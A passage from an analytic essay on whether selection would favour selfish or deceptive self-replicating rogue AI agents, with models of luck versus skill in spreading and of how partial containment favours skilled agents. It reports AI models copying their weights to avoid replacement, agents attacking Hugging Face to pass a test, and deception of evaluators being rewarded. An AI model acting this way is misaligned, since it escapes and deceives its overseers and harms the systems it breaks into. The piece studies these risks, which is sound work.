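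Dividing the variance as before, with each pairing equally common, attributes about 27% to place, 1% to type, 1% to the interaction and 71% to chance. The figure for type would be misleading on its own, because type would account for about 8% of the variance if every agent started on the office network and almost none if every agent started beside a GPU server. S therefore depends on where a population's founders start as well as on what they are like. A single spread in which A began on the locked network and C beside the server would also be misleading, because C would probably win even though, from any given place in the table, it does better than A only by luck.

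Whether an interaction appears can depend on whether researchers compare differences or ratios. In the swap at the start of this section, A left 20 more copies than B from both places, which suggests no interaction. But A left 1.25 times as many copies as B from the better place and three times as many from the worse one, which suggests there was an interaction. Ratios are usually the more natural measure because copies make further copies, but researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

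### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to study only survivors. Suppose 200 identical agents each make ten attempts to copy themselves, with a 20% chance of success each time. The average agent makes two copies, but there is about a 72% chance that at least one makes six or more. Anyone who examined that agent might look for a trait to explain why it made at least three times the average number of copies. In a rerun, it would make about two copies on average, like the others.

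Reruns can have the same problem if they start from the wrong individuals. Escondo and Ferguson tested this in *Summarizing Populations* with simulated populations of 1,000 simple organisms. They restarted evolution from many points in each population's past and counted how often it reached the best possible result. Compared with restarting from the whole population as it was at the time, restarting from an ancestor of the eventual winner gave higher success rates, and restarting from the most common organism gave lower ones. For agents, the rerun should begin with all the original founders, including those that left no copies. A descendant of the winner might already carry useful notes or passwords, so starting from it would give every new run some of the benefits of the winner's luck.

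Choosing the measurement period after seeing the results is another error, because that choice can decide which type wins, as it does for Slammer and Code Red. Checking the results repeatedly also creates false findings, even if nobody deliberately picks a favorable period. If researchers compare two equally good types at ten evenly spaced points as the runs accumulate, and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, they will report a difference about 19% of the time. They should fix the number of runs, the length of each run and the measure of success in advance.

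Finally, some investigators might define an agent's fitness as the number of copies it made. The claim that the fittest agents spread the most would then be true by definition. Salganik and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring a song's quality in one group of people and its success in others. Researchers can do the same with agents by ranking the types on half of the runs and checking whether the ranking predicts the results of the other half. If it predicts no better than guessing, the ranking probably reflects little except luck.

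## What a finding of luck would and would not imply

A crossed test might show that starting places and chance explain nearly all the differences in how many copies agents leave. That would be partly reassuring, because selection can do little to make agents better at spreading if their traits hardly affect how much they spread. It need not reassure people who worry about rogue AI for other reasons.

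### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy some far more than others.

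Hendrycks then argues that selection usually favours "selfish" behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Such behaviour usually helps organisms reproduce, while altruism evolves only in special conditions, such as when it benefits relatives or others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts these conditions would hold between people and far more capable AI systems. Companies and governments would adopt whichever agents helped them beat their rivals, and those agents would tend to deceive, seek power and follow weak moral constraints.

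In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework to reply that a process can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. AI developers borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and they often make large redesigns instead of small changes. Boudry and Friederich also list S, the dependence of success on intrinsic features, as one of the framework's dimensions, but they do not estimate it for AI systems. Their argument depends mainly on who does the selecting.

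Boudry and Friederich's main comparison is with domestication. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. People also decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so they can select against selfishness. Competition between companies need not prevent this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand it. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but think it is crucial to which traits will evolve.

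This reply does not cover rogue agents, because nobody controls how they reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own, and the dangers Hendrycks describes could follow. They offer some hope that intelligent agents might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. That is possible, but the agents' plans might not suit anyone else.

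S therefore matters most where the argument from domestication fails. If luck determined which rogue agents spread, that would be a separate reason to doubt that selection would shape them. It would have little bearing on Hendrycks's main case, the market for AI, because customers choose models largely for what the models can do.

### The 2026 exchange about feral AI

The debate resumed in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI*. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry replied in Quillette in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which restates the case for domestication and argues that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest.

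In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the essay, Boudry discusses their objections in detail. One objection is that farmers select for traits such as milk and fur, which do not affect how easily people can control an animal, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which is what gives people control over animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak for agents because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to break into computers.

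Boudry nevertheless finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release. Boudry thinks the likely result is a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Boudry also agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect containment favours whatever can get around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

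That warning depends on S. Antibiotics produce resistance because the bacteria that survive differ from those that die. Takedowns have the same effect when they target a pattern of behaviour, but not when they remove agents only because of where they run. A finding of low S might therefore no longer hold once defenders begin hunting agents by their behaviour.

### A model that leaves out luck

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the argument about selection a mathematical form. In this model AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. The amount of program n in the next generation is

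yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m at time t, fₘ is its fitness (the computing power people allot to its successors), and Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n.

In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if each program designs one successor that is worse than itself. Harris shows that fitness must approach the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that made it and makes only further locked copies, so locked copies preserve any improvement even if later designs are worse.

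Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independently evolving parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same locking condition, both parts approach their highest reachable values. If capability could contribute at most five units and deception at most two, average fitness would approach seven, and the population would become as deceptive as it could usefully be. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

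This result supports Hendrycks's worry about systems that people breed, but it cannot show whether luck would protect against the same outcome among rogue agents. In the model, a program's fitness depends only on the program, so two identical programs always do equally well. The equation determines population shares exactly, with no chance events. Harris in effect assumes that S is as high as possible.

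### How low S weakens the argument

For selection to shape rogue agents as Hendrycks expects, traits that favour replication have to accumulate over many generations. Harris derives a version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that shows how S affects this. If offspring are exact copies, average fitness f̄ changes in one generation by

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

Var(f) is the variance in fitness between types. Suppose two equally common types average 1.2 and 1.0 copies. Their mean is 1.1 and the variance between them is 0.01, so average fitness rises by about 0.009. If both types averaged 1.1 copies, average fitness would not rise, even if a few lucky agents left hundreds of copies and the rest left none.

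Luck also makes it harder for each new improvement to survive. By the formula 2s/σ² given earlier, a 2% advantage that first appears in one agent survives about 4% of the time if the variance in copies is 1, so it would have to arise about 25 times on average before it lasted. If the variance is 11, as in the earlier example of very unequal success, it would have to arise about 275 times. A series of ten such improvements would take about 2,750 appearances instead of 250. If agents copy their weights exactly and rarely change their software, that many appearances could take a long time.

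This weakens the argument but does not refute it. Even a difference that explains very little of the variance can determine which type takes over a large population, given enough independent founders and stable conditions. A high S would not prove Hendrycks right either, because the trait that helped agents spread might be skill at installing software, which does not make an agent more deceptive or power-seeking.

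### Size, harm and goals

A population can grow very large even if its members are identical, as the Slammer worm's did. If every rogue agent were identical and made one copy a day, S would be zero, but the population would still double every day. Its size depends on how many copies agents make on average and how long they last.

A low S would also not show that the agents were harmless, since they might all share the same dangerous ability. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that if an army selected AI systems for how well they kill, those systems would still be domesticated, because people controlled their reproduction.

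The agents' goals are a harder question, because they can come from training, before a model escapes, as well as from selection. When success depends mostly on luck and copying is exact, a population tends to keep its founders' traits. That is good if the founders were cautious and obedient, but a habit of deceiving people would persist just as well.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They also note that AI systems can already copy themselves, an ability that is not yet a result of evolution but that they think could make uncontrolled evolution possible. If so, low S might slow the later stages, but it could not remove an ability that agents had from the start.

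In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that training does not give AI self-serving goals. A language model can produce deceptive text, just as it can declare its love in a romantic story, because it has learned how such text usually continues. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. According to Boudry, a deployed model gains no such benefit, since its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

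That may be right about a chatbot whose developer decides when to replace it. It is less convincing for a rogue agent, which might last longer and make more copies if it persuaded an administrator that it was an ordinary program. An agent can also do harm without any wish to survive. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they had not evolved by competing to copy themselves. Boudry's argument gives some reason to doubt that training produces a general drive for power, but much less reason to expect escaped agents to behave well.

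Another argument for expecting selfish behaviour, known as instrumental convergence, does not involve evolution. It holds that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to pursue both. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their joint paper without trying to answer it, and Boudry has since called it weak and speculative. S has no bearing on whether the argument is right, because it would apply even to a single agent that had never copied itself.

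### Willingness to make the first attempt

Measuring S only among agents that try to spread can miss selection on whether agents try at all. Air and colleagues distinguish the capability to self-replicate from the propensity to attempt it, and their experiment measures capability. An agent needs both to leave any copies. If some types usually refuse to try, they will tend to leave fewer copies, even if luck alone determines how much the agents that do try spread.

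In a hypothetical population, 500 willing agents try to copy themselves 90% of the time, and 500 reluctant agents try 44% of the time. These rates are roughly the shares of runs in which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, respectively, did not refuse in Palisade's tests. We assume that each attempt, by either type, has a 20% chance of producing a copy.

| | Willing type | Reluctant type |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 500 |
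| Agents that try | 450 | 220 |
| Average copies made | 90 | 44 |
| Copies per attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copies per agent | 0.18 | 0.088 |

Among the 670 agents that try, only luck separates those that succeed from those that fail. Across all 1,000 agents, the willing type makes about twice as many copies as the other type, but the difference between the types explains less than 2% of the variance in success. If agents survive and keep finding openings, however, the willing type will outnumber the other by about five to one after 20 rounds.

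An investigator who looked only at attempted break-ins would miss this, so refusals have to count as failures here too. A test should also report refusals separately, so that readers can tell an unwilling type from an incapable one.

Selection for willingness may happen before anyone starts measuring the rogue population. If only agents willing to leave their test environments ever become rogue, every founder will be willing, and there will be no difference in willingness for S to measure. The population would still be very unlike the AI systems most people use. Boudry may well be right that developers have made the typical model obedient, but the agents that escape are unlikely to be typical.

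However, willingness is only partly a trait. Prompt wording affected it in Palisade's tests, and impossible tasks affected it among OpenAI's agents. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. So circumstances can affect which agents try as well as which succeed. To find out how much of the filter is due to the agents themselves, researchers would have to give different types of agent the same prompts and tasks and compare how often they refuse.

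### What happens when defenders close the easiest openings

Securing vulnerable machines reduces the number of copies agents can make, but it can also make skill more important. Suppose skilled and ordinary agents can both use 10% of the machines they try, and only skilled agents can use a further 2%. Their success rates are 12% and 10%, so skilled agents succeed 1.2 times as often as ordinary ones. If defenders then secure most of the machines that both can use, leaving only 1%, the success rates fall to 3% and 1%, and skilled agents succeed three times as often.

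Both types do worse, and the gap between them stays at two percentage points. Whether the higher ratio matters depends on how long agents last. If nobody removes them and each makes one attempt per round, the skilled type grows by a factor of 1.12 per round before the change and 1.03 after it, compared with 1.10 and 1.01 for the ordinary type. The ratio of the skilled type's growth factor to the ordinary type's rises only from 1.018 to 1.020, but the average size of a skilled founder's lineage after 50 rounds falls from about 290 agents to about four.

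The ratio matters much more if agents disappear after a limited number of attempts. The table assumes that each type starts with 1,000 agents, that each agent disappears after 40 attempts, and that machines do not run out.

| | Easy machines left open | Most easy machines secured |
|---|---|---|
| Average copies per skilled agent | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Average copies per ordinary agent | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Skilled agents after five generations | About 2.5 million | About 2,500 |
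| Ordinary agents after five generations | About 1 million | About 10 |
| Skilled share of the population | 71% | 99.6% |

When agents make between about 33 and 100 attempts each, securing the easy machines nearly eliminates the ordinary type but lets the skilled type keep growing slowly. With fewer attempts both types die out, and with more both grow. Within that range, defenders would soon face a population made up almost entirely of agents that can exploit the harder machines, and any later improvement would start from those agents. Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect containment applies here, even though the defenders never targeted the ordinary type.

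There is still good reason to secure machines. In the example, securing most of the easy ones makes the total population about 1,400 times smaller after five generations. A lineage with a single skilled founder would survive about 32% of the time, down from 99%. More dangerous variants would also have fewer opportunities to appear. If one copy in 100,000 acquired a useful change, the five generations would produce an average of 0.1 such changes, compared with about 46 if the easy machines were left open.

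Ordinary agents could slow a skilled lineage for a while by occupying machines it could otherwise use. But the skilled type would still leave 1.2 times as many copies per generation as the ordinary type, enough for a lead of about six to one after ten generations, and the machines would be full of rogue agents in the meantime.

The ratio rises to three only because defenders secure the easy machines but not the harder ones. If they secured 90% of both kinds, the success rates would be 1.2% for skilled agents and 1% for ordinary ones, and the ratio would stay at 1.2. With 40 attempts each, skilled agents would then average 0.48 copies and ordinary agents 0.4, so both types would die out.
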